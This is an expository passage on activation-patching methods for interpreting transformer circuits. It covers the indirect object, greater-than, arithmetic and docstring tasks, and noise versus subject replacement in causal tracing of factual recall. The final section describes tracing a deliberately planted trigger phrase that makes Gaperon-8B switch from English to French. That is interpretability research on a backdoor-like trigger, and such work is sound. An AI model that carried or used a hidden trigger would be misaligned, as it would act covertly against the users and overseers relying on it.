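The S2 swap shows that the S-Inhibition Heads help select the name, but not what information they use. Their output might reduce attention to the word "John" wherever it occurs, or to the position where the subject first appeared, whatever name is there. For "John and Mary … John" the two signals have the same effect, and the S2 swap reverses both.

Wang and colleagues built altered datasets that change the signals separately. Each dataset keeps the subject's name, replaces it with a random one or swaps it with the IO's name. It also either keeps S1's position or swaps it with the IO's. This gives six combinations, including the unchanged prompts. Wang and colleagues copied the output of all four S-Inhibition Heads from each dataset into runs on the original prompts. The table gives the resulting logit differences in favour of the original IO, with an example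 of each kind of source prompt for the clean prompt "John and Mary … John".

| Name signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 (John and Mary … John) | −0.99 (Mary and John … John) |
| Random | 2.45 (Alice and Bob … Alice) | −1.96 (Bob and Alice … Alice) |
| Inverted | 1.77 (Mary and John … Mary) | −3.16 (John and Mary … Mary) |

Both signals affect the output, but position has the larger effect. Inverting only the name lowers the logit difference by 1.78, while inverting only the position lowers it by 4.54 and makes the model rank the subject above the indirect object. A researcher who used only the full swap would correctly conclude that these heads carry the subject's name, but would miss the stronger position signal.

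The effects roughly add up. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and let $S_{\text{name}}$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted one. Wang and colleagues approximate the results by

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. For "Mary and John … John", the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with the measured −0.99. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding that constant would reduce the mean error to about 3%. A small part of the preference for the IO therefore seems not to depend on either signal.

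Wang and colleagues used the same approach to find where the position signal comes from. When they patched the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from prompts with an altered position, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching from prompts with other names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads therefore carry the position of S1 but almost no information about which name is there.

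"Position" could mean the place of S1 counted from the start of the text, its distance from S2, or its rank as the first or second name. To test the count from the start, Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before patching, so that count doesn't seem to matter. They expect the signal to be mostly the distance. But a longer opening also keeps the names in the same order, and exchanging the names changes both their order and the distance, so neither change can show which one matters. Adding words between S1 and S2 would change only the distance.

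Mueller and colleagues later included the two signals in their benchmark as separate variables, with counterfactual prompts that invert the name, the position or both. They found evidence that the variables can be separated within the four S-Inhibition Heads.

### Narrow changes for exploring, wide ones for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore a model and wide ones to confirm a hypothesis. When exploring, a researcher patches one component at a time to learn what each does, and a narrow change leaves few possible explanations for an effect. If a head matters in an order swap, for instance, the reason is probably position, since the subject's name has not changed.

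Narrow changes also make single patches more reliable. Copying one clean activation into a corrupted run often understates a component's importance because the components it works with are still corrupted, while copying one corrupted activation into a clean run often overstates it because damage to any necessary component lowers the score. Both problems shrink when the rest of the model's activations differ less between the two runs.

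Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a bound on the disagreement between the two directions. Let the restoring effect be the rise in score when a clean activation enters the corrupted run, and the breaking effect the fall when a corrupted activation enters the clean run. Then

$$|\text{breaking} - \text{restoring}| \le \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot c$$

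Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $c$ measures the curvature of the later computation. Similar prompts usually make both differences small. If the later computation is linear, $c$ is 0 and the two directions agree for any pair of prompts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each of the two effects. With name swaps, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With ABC prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

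Across 1,000 ABC pairs, restoring Name Mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head. Breaking it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, probably because other heads compensate in an otherwise clean run. Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect when knocking out all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads have the opposite problem. All nine ranked in the top 26 by breaking effect, but only head 5.5 did by restoring effect, at 19th. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the ABC prompt has no repeated name for these heads to work on. Even if a patch supplied the missing position signal, it could only direct the Name Movers to "Bob", because "Mary" is not in the prompt. The S2 swap keeps "Mary" in the prompt, and restoring 5.5 alone had a detectable effect.

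A narrow change can still keep an experiment from detecting part of a circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by breaking effect, all four Induction Heads fell outside the top 26 with name swaps, although head 5.5 came second with ABC prompts. They attribute this to the similarity between the swapped and original prompts, since these heads' effects depend heavily on what the rest of the model is doing. The type of swap may also matter, because a full swap keeps the subject's position fixed, and the Induction Heads carry information about that position. This would also explain why Zhang and Nanda detected 5.5 with an S2 swap, which changes the position.

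Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a circuit with prompts that vary every variable in the hypothesis. The researcher corrupts all the components outside the circuit at once and checks that the model still gives the right answer. When Wang and colleagues did this using average activations from ABC prompts, their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, or 3.10 out of 3.56. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead inserted activations from individual ABC prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 1.44 rather than 0.46, so the result also depends on how the researcher uses the corrupted prompts.

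A circuit can pass the test without the heads that carry a variable if the prompts hold that variable fixed. Suppose a researcher used full swaps to test a hypothesised circuit that left out the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. The test would replace those heads' activations with ones that carry the same position, which barely affects the logit difference, so the incomplete circuit would probably pass. ABC prompts remove the position signal and reveal that the circuit is incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, knocking out the four Induction Heads reduced the circuit's logit difference from 3.10 to 0.97, and knocking out the three Duplicate Token Heads reduced it to 0.60.

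## Templates for years, sums and function arguments

In the indirect object task, any single-token first name can fill a name slot. Numbers need more care because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep one number whole and split another into pieces. A model can often predict the right function argument without using the information under study. Researchers have dealt with both problems by restricting what may go into each slot.

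### A start year that rules nothing out

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 45 is a sensible continuation. The template varies the noun (120 words for things that have a duration), the century (11 to 17) and the last two digits of the start year (02 to 98).

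The prompt stops after "17", so the model must complete the year with one two-digit token. This is natural only for years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, such as 1745, which becomes "17" and "45". Common years, including multiples of 100, are single tokens. Because "1700" is always one token, "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text, and GPT-2's failure to predict "00" would not be evidence about its ability with numbers. Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded all single-token years. The split also puts the last two digits in a separate token, so a researcher can change them without changing the century or shifting any later word.

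They scored the model by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

$YY$ is the two-digit start year, and $p_y$ is the probability of the continuation $y$. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts, and its top prediction was always valid.

For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. Nearly every two-digit number is a valid continuation of "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", so the replacement removes the lower limit. Drawing a random year would only move the limit, often in a direction that doesn't affect the score. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over the years after the start year, up to 99. Its score on the clean prompt is then 1. The table shows its score on three corrupted prompts, with only years after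 the clean start year counted as valid.

| Clean year | Corrupted to 01 | Corrupted to 20 | Corrupted to 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 94 | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.73 |

If the corrupted year is later than the clean one, the score doesn't fall at all and a patch has nothing to restore. Since 01 is earlier than every clean year, the score always falls, but by very different amounts. Late start years will dominate an average over prompts. (GPT-2 small actually favours the 15 to 20 years after the start year, so for a clean year like 45 the real drop should be larger than the table suggests.)

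Replacing the start year with 01 has two drawbacks. First, the result can be ambiguous. If patching an activation from a 1701 prompt into a 1745 prompt makes the limit disappear, the activation may have carried the year 01, or the patch may have damaged the mechanism that applies limits. By contrast, an activation from a 1762 prompt that moves the limit to 62 must have carried the year. Second, GPT-2 small doesn't treat 01 as an ordinary year. Hanna and colleagues found that a head that reads the start year attends to it only weakly when it is 01. Patching just the inputs that determine where such heads attend lowered performance by 15%.

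Zhang and Nanda repeated their head-by-head sweep on this task, using 01 prompts as the corrupted prompts. With logit difference as the metric, they detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. Adding noise to the start year instead gave much less clear results. All of the detected heads except 10.4 are also in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found with path patching, which contains three more heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 8.8. At the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the start year and pass it to the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which raise the probability of later years. When Hanna and colleagues gave clean prompts only to this circuit and 01 prompts to the rest of the model, the probability difference was still 0.727. When they swapped the inputs, it was −0.366.

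The 01 replacement can't show how the model comes to predict a later year, because both prompts contain "lasted from". Reversing the direction, as in "The war ended in the year 1745 and started in the year 17", is unlikely to help. The answer should be below 45, but GPT-2 small still predicts later years, using the same circuit. The two prompts would therefore produce much the same behaviour, leaving little for a patch to transfer.

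### Operands, operators and results

Arithmetic prompts allow finer distinctions because the researcher can calculate the answer each hypothesis predicts. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) mainly studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They asked questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" after two solved examples. They limited operands and results to whole numbers from 1 to 300 because the tokenizer splits larger ones into several tokens. With a single-token result, the researcher can read the probability of the whole answer from one prediction.

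Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the study with operands from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication. The range for multiplication is narrower because its results grow much faster (23 × 23 is 529). They also discarded prompts that GPT-J answered wrongly, which matters because the model got only about two thirds of Stolfo and colleagues' questions right.

Stolfo and colleagues used three kinds of prompt pair. The last column below gives the share of the effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, that came from the later half of the layers at the last token. (The second question in the top row is invented.)

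| What changes | Example | Answers | Late MLPs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands and result | Sum of 11 and 7; sum of 25 and 14 | 18; 39 | 40.2% |
| Operator and result | Sum of 11 and 7; product of 11 and 7 | 18; 77 | 31.4% |
| Operands only | Sum of 25 and 7; sum of 14 and 18 | 32; 32 | 4.4% |

Changing the operands and the result produced large effects at the operand tokens in the first layer, as expected when those tokens are replaced. At the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 also had large effects. Changing the operator gave a similar pattern, except that the early effects were at the word for the operation. Neither comparison shows whether the late MLPs carry the operands or the result, because the result changes in both.

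When the operands changed but the result didn't, the effect of the late MLPs almost vanished, while the largest attention effects stayed in about the same layers. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings information about the operands to the last token, where the MLPs around layers 19 and 20 add the result. The late MLPs' share fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B, from 43.2% to 5.8%, and in LLaMA 7B, from 36.1% to 7.5%. It was also low (8.7%) when GPT-J only had to find a number stated in the prompt, so these MLPs do more than help output numbers.

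The score exaggerates the contrast, however. Let $r$ be the answer to the prompt that supplies the activation and $r'$ the answer to the prompt that receives it. With $P$ for probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ for those after it, the effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Zhang and Nanda point out that $P(r)$ is usually tiny, which makes the first term very large. Suppose a patch raises the probability of $r$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.6 to 0.3. The first term is 99, the second is 1, and the effect is 50. If both prompts have the same answer, the formula reduces to

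$$\frac{(P^*-P)^2}{2\,P\,P^*}$$

The same fall from 0.6 to 0.3 now counts as only 0.25. Expressing the effects as shares removes only part of this difference in scale, because small changes are squared.

Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Stolfo and colleagues obtained consistent results with a score based on log probabilities. The largest MLP effects at the last token were at layers 19 and 20 when the result changed and at layers 14 to 18 when it didn't, and a difference in scale alone wouldn't move the peak. In the pairs with equal results, patches at layers 19 and 20 were more likely to correct a wrong answer, whereas patches at layers 14 to 17 were more likely to make a right answer wrong.

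Even so, holding the result fixed can't separate every hypothesis. Suppose we patch from "the sum of 25 and 7" into "the sum of 14 and 18". An activation that holds the first operand should give 25 + 18 = 43, and one that holds the second should give 14 + 7 = 21. One that holds the result should leave the answer at 32, but so should one that holds both operands. Patching an attention layer probably still has an effect because each layer transfers only part of the operand information, leaving the model with a mixture of old and new numbers.

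### Function arguments

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, studied a small model without MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. A docstring is the text inside a Python function that describes what it does. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments in order, each after the marker ":param". Here is the template filled with example words:

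```
def port(self, oil, vote, load, size, files, last):
    """cup tree song

    :param load: sun hill
    :param size: bag line
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", which follows "size" in the first line. Every slot takes a random single-token word, so the model can't predict the argument's name from the function's purpose.

The arguments "oil" and "vote" were added to rule out two shortcuts. In the original version of the task, the documentation started with the function's first argument, "load". The model could then have found "files" by taking the third argument for the third ":param" line, or by choosing the earliest name that had not already occurred twice. With the extra arguments, both shortcuts give the wrong word. The only one of Heimersheim and Janiak's three candidate methods that still works is to find the last documented argument in the definition and take the next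 one. The extra arguments also lowered accuracy from about 75% to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing among the arguments.

Heimersheim and Janiak made three corrupted versions of each prompt and patched activations from each version into the clean run, one head and position at a time. The table lists the main heads they found with each version.

| Corruption | Words replaced at random | Heads, and where they write |
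|---|---|---|
| Answer | "files" in the definition | 3.0 and 3.6, at the last position |
| Definition | "load" and "size" in the definition | 1.4, at the comma after "size"; 2.0, at "files"; 3.0 and 3.6, at the last position |
| Documentation | "load" and "size" in the docstring | 1.4, at the last position |

Replacing the answer identifies the heads that copy it to the output. Replacing the earlier arguments in the definition shows how the information that "size" precedes "files" reaches the position of "files". Head 1.4 moves this information from "size" to the comma, and head 2.0 moves it from the comma to "files". Replacing the names in the docstring shows how the name of the argument just described reaches the last position. Head 1.4 carries "size" there from the docstring, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then attend to the position in the definition that follows "size".

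Head 1.4 therefore has two different functions, and patching it at all positions together would not have separated them. Zhang and Nanda replaced only the answer, and they detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 under every score but never detected 1.4. Patching 1.4 at the comma after "size" could not have had any effect, because the comma comes before the changed word.

None of the three corruptions changes the ":param" markers, so they all missed head 0.2, which helps head 1.4 find the word after a marker. Heimersheim and Janiak found it only with a separate experiment that replaced a marker. In short test prompts, head 1.4 looked for an earlier match when its current token was "param", but was practically inactive with most other words, such as "lemon". Replacing the marker with a random word could therefore switch off a head as well as remove the marker's information.

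As a final check, they kept eight heads clean and gave all the others activations from corrupted prompts. The model then chose the right argument 42% of the time.

### Results for the allowed fillings

These datasets support conclusions only about the template fillings they allow, and an average over those fillings can still hide failures. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*) paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones for every task. For each of the million pairs, they set every connection outside the published circuit to its value on the corrupted prompt and measured how far the output distribution moved from the full model's.

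In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, whose arguments included "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't occur in the clean prompt. Random words are evidently not interchangeable, and "file" may be special because programmers often use it as an argument name. The greater-than circuit did better, matching the full model's top prediction even in its ten worst pairs. Its worst pairs had a very late clean year, such as 94, where the 01 replacement changes the set of valid answers most.

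Other limits come from the wording around the slots. Hanna and colleagues tested their greater-than circuit on prompts with different wording. It recovered 98.8% of GPT-2 small's performance when the event "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% when the numbers were prices. It recovered only 67.8% for a list of increasing years, but adding one MLP and two attention heads to the circuit raised that figure.

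The tokenizer can narrow a dataset further. LLaMA 7B's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, so for that model Stolfo and colleagues could use only questions with single-digit answers. Adding whole numbers never involves a carry when the answer is a single digit, so the addition results for LLaMA can't show how the model handles carrying.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which encodes most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, to test whether a circuit for one kind of addition prompt works on another. The corrupted prompt is an unrelated sum with the same number of tokens, such as "27 + 13 =" for "10 + 50 =". In three of five comparisons, which varied the wording or the number of operands, each circuit also worked on the other kind of prompt. In the other two, only one of the circuits did. A circuit for adding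 two numbers may therefore not fully explain addition in general.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also concludes that the model writes the result at the last token. The two prompts in each patching pair have different sums, and the model must answer both correctly before patching. A patch counts as a success only if the model then outputs exactly the sum from the prompt that supplied the activations. Under this criterion, general damage can't be counted as a partial success, as it can with a recovery ratio.

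Changing the operator is still useful because it leaves the numbers unchanged. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) flips the sign in a problem and then restores the original activations of a numeric circuit at the last token. Across 13 models, how much of the original preference this restored on a problem was related to whether the model solved it correctly.

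Isolating the carry requires a tighter restriction. For example, 47 + 35 and 41 + 35 have the same tens digits, but only the first has a carry from the units, so the tens digit of the answer is 8 in the first and 7 in the second. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) patches between matched problems with opposite carries, using two versions of a model from different stages of training. The patch made the model favour the digit predicted by the other carry in 42.2% of cases, but the model never produced the complete predicted answer. Because only 15 pairs were eligible, this is weak evidence about where the model stores the carry.

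## Noise or a replaced subject in factual recall

A prompt about a fact is harder to corrupt than a sum, where any number in the right range can fill a slot. To replace the Space Needle in "The Space Needle is in the city of", a researcher needs another landmark whose name has the same number of tokens and whose city the model also predicts correctly. The best-known patching experiment on factual recall avoided this search by leaving the text unchanged and adding random noise to the subject, the thing the fact is about.

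### Restoring one state at a time

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They let the model continue prompts about known facts and kept 1,000 texts in which it named the right answer before any other capitalised word. Each prompt stops just before the answer, which the model predicts with an average probability of 27.0%.

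The clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same text. In the corrupted run, the code adds noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens and leaves the other embeddings unchanged. It draws the noise for each vector component independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The patched run keeps this noise but restores the residual stream at one layer and one position to its value from the clean run.

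Meng and colleagues swept over all layers and positions, and used ten draws of noise for each prompt so that the results would not depend on a single draw. The noise reduced the answer's average probability to 8.47%, and they give the total effect as 18.6 points. They scored each patch by its indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

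The largest average indirect effect was 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. An appendix gives a smaller rise at this site, from 8.47% to 15.0%. Patches in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there, but the large effect at the subject token was a new finding.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, the largest effect was 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

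### How much noise to add

Meng and colleagues used noise of three standard deviations because they found that one was too weak. With one, the model's predictions hardly changed, so the patches had little to restore.

The geometry of the embeddings helps to explain why. In a space with many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. If the noise has $k$ times the standard deviation of the embeddings, the cosine between a typical embedding and its noised version is about

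$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. With noise of one standard deviation, the cosine is 0.71, so the noised vector still resembles the original word's embedding. With three standard deviations, the cosine is 0.32, and the noised vector is about 3.2 times as long as a normal embedding.

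Meng and colleagues tried two other kinds of noise, and both had smaller total effects that were still large enough for tracing. One was uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is only 1.7, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so we would expect a smaller effect. The other matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings. Apart from a constant shift, this noise is about as large as the spherical noise that was too weak, so its direction probably matters too. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and noise along those directions seems to hide a word better.

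Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of noise more systematically in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The table shows the effect of restoring one expert's contribution in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The last column is the gain divided by the fall.

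| Noise (standard deviations) | Fall in logit difference from noise | Gain from restoring the expert | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The gain is small at one standard deviation and levels off from two to four, but the share restored stays almost constant. In this case, weak noise made the effect harder to measure without changing the expert's relative importance. But Lu and colleagues had chosen the layer and the expert using noise of three standard deviations, so the table can't show whether a sweep with weaker noise would have picked the same ones.

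Researchers measure the standard deviation of the embeddings in different ways. Meng and colleagues sampled embeddings over a body of text, while Lu and colleagues used the model's whole embedding matrix. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues list a noise level of 0.025. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lists 0.094 for the same model and cites Meng and colleagues for the method. Replicating an experiment therefore requires the noise level used as well as the rule for setting it.

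In the main experiment, the noise ends at the last subject token, which is also where the effect of patching peaks. A patch might work there only because it restores the last damaged position. To check this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the last subject token.

The peak is an average, and individual facts can differ from it. For the fact about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token of the name. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Both ranges are outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods based on Meng and colleagues' results change the weights.

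### Matched pairs of facts

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the same site appears when a different subject replaces the original. They built 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' facts. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the answers "Paris" and "Kyoto". Another replaces the baseball player Honus Wagner with Don Shula, whose sport was football. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted prompt.

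They restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With a replaced subject, the peak barely stood out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. (A noised prompt has no competing answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda borrowed the one from the paired prompt to compute the logit difference.)

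Restoring several layers together also raises the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, they found at most a weak peak with either corruption. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, restoring five layers at once gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. They suggest that a window of clean outputs may keep corrupted information from passing through several layers in a row, or that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

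Replacing the subject supports a different part of Meng and colleagues' conclusion better than adding noise does. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token stands out more with a replaced subject than with noise, although the middle layers stand out less. With noise and logit difference, the last token has a smaller effect than the middle tokens. The choice of score matters about as much here as the choice of corruption.

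One likely reason for the different peaks is that the two methods remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple keeps the subject a famous landmark, so patching components that only recognise a landmark should have little effect. Noise hides both which landmark the subject is and that it is a landmark at all. A patch that restores only "famous landmark" could then raise the probability of "Paris", since Paris has many famous landmarks. The peak with noise may therefore reflect both recognising the subject and recalling its city, while the peak with replacement mostly reflects recalling the city.

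Competition between answers may also play a part. When the subject is replaced, the unpatched activations continue to support the new subject's answer, "Kyoto". Noise introduces no competing answer, so a partial restoration may have more influence on the output. Neither explanation makes the noise result wrong, and Zhang and Nanda state that they are not claiming it is illusory or overly inflated.

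Editing the model can't easily settle which account is right, because edits can work well at layers where tracing finds little. Meng and colleagues changed facts by altering MLP weights at the site they had found, but a successful edit is weak evidence for the trace. Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit in GPT-J was almost unrelated to where noise-based tracing located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

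### Other tasks, other differences

Replacement can give a higher peak than noise. Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the two operands of sums in GPT-J, with noise or by replacing them with other random numbers, and restored one MLP at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. So a researcher can't correct a noise result by dividing it by a standard factor.

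The table lists the heads that helped the model on the greater-than task and shows how much less clear Zhang and Nanda's results became when they used noise instead of the 01 replacement.

| Corruption | Score | Heads detected |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by 01 | Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Replaced by 01 | Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
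| Noise | Probability | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

When the year is replaced, the heads found by probability are a subset of those found by logit difference. With noise, the two lists share only heads 7.10 and 9.1, and head 6.1 helps the model under one score and hurts it under the other. The longest list, which comes from noise, includes five of the seven heads in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found with path patching. Two of them, 5.5 and 8.8, don't appear under either score when the year is replaced. But a researcher who didn't already know the circuit couldn't tell these heads from the false detections.

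The docstring task shows a similar pattern. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the correct argument in the function's definition. Using logit difference, they detected heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the answer, but also five other heads at the last position, two early heads at other positions and four heads that hurt performance. One of the five was head 1.4, which Heimersheim and Janiak had found to move the previous argument's name from the docstring to the last position. The noise had not changed the docstring, so it may have disturbed the head's attention instead of removing information that the head normally carries. When Zhang and Nanda used probability as the score, they detected only 3.0 and 3.6 with either corruption.

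### Missing information or a broken mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, producing inputs and activations unlike those in training. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple still gives the model an ordinary sentence, but no training text produced a vector three times as long as a normal embedding and pointing in an arbitrary direction. If the later layers respond to such a vector in unusual ways, a patch may measure both how well those layers handle noise and where the model stores the fact.

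The evidence comes from the Name Mover Heads in the indirect object task, which copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts such as "John and Mary … John", these heads give the indirect object, "Mary", an average attention of 0.58. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the first "John" becomes the indirect object and the heads attend to it in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John".

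Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads gave a recovery of 1.04 after a replacement but only 0.49 after noise. It also returned the Name Movers' attention almost to normal after the replacement, but the attention stayed abnormal after noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also reaches the Name Movers by other routes, so restoring the S-Inhibition Heads isn't enough.

The split in attention is weaker evidence than the failed repair. Noise on the second "John" hides which name occurs twice, and without this information a model should favor neither name, even if all its heads work normally. The ordinary sentence "John and Mary … Alice" also lacks a repeated name. If the Name Movers also divided their attention evenly on that prompt, the 0.26 and 0.21 would show only that the information is missing. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads on that prompt would also provide a fairer comparison for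 the 0.49, since it would separate the effect of noise from the effect of removing the repetition. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

Noise also disrupted head 0.10, one of the Duplicate Token Heads. Its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared, and it appeared to hurt performance by two of the three scores. Because the head is in the first layer, it reads the noised embedding directly.

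In other respects, the two corruptions agreed well on this task. Measured by logit difference, noise on the second "John" detected every head that the replacement did, plus head 3.0, which belongs to the known circuit. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, both methods found the same three Name Movers and two Negative Name Movers. Noise can evidently disturb a mechanism enough to change the size of a recovery without much changing which heads stand out.

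Noise even had an advantage when Zhang and Nanda used probability as the score. It left the indirect object with a probability of 0.13 instead of 0.03, which left enough room for the effect of head 11.10 to pass the threshold.

### Common words instead of noise

A more recent experiment, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), compares noise with real words unrelated to the original ones. It uses Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger in its training data. The model switches from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase, which takes up nine tokens.

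To corrupt a prompt, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of random common words such as "the", "of" and "and". Meng and colleagues had instead added noise to the original embeddings, using three standard deviations rather than one. Kulumba and colleagues' noise vectors are roughly as long as real embeddings but contain no information about the original word.

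The score is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Its median was about 5.5 with the phrase intact, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words. The scores also varied more with noise, and in one case the French tokens still had the higher average logit. Noise usually removed the switch to French, but it didn't reliably restore normal English. When Kulumba and colleagues let the model continue generating text after adding noise, it produced degenerate text in six of ten cases, such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags.

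They then restored the clean residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Both corruptions used the same 30 prompts, with five random draws for each. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. Their results for the importance of the last layer's MLP also agreed.

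The difference at layer 3 is too large to come from the different baselines. Going by the medians, a recovery of 47% with common words corresponds to a patched score of about 1.3, so the model leans towards French. A recovery of 1% with noise leaves the score at about −0.8. This result contradicts Kulumba and colleagues' claim that noise inflates recovery in the early layers.

Their explanation of the gap itself is more convincing. At layer 3, the last position doesn't yet hold all the information about the phrase, and heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to collect the rest from the earlier tokens. If those tokens contain noise, the heads can't use them, and the restored state helps little. Common words give the heads input that is closer to normal. From layer 7 on, the last position already holds the necessary information, so the contents of the other positions matter much less.

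The noise problem also appeared when Kulumba and colleagues patched in the other direction, copying a corrupted state into the clean run at the last position. Corruption with common words removed about 95% of the preference for French. Noise removed more than 100%, so a single noised state pushed the score below that of a fully corrupted prompt. A researcher who saw only that number might think the patched position was suppressing French, when the excess probably came from the noise.

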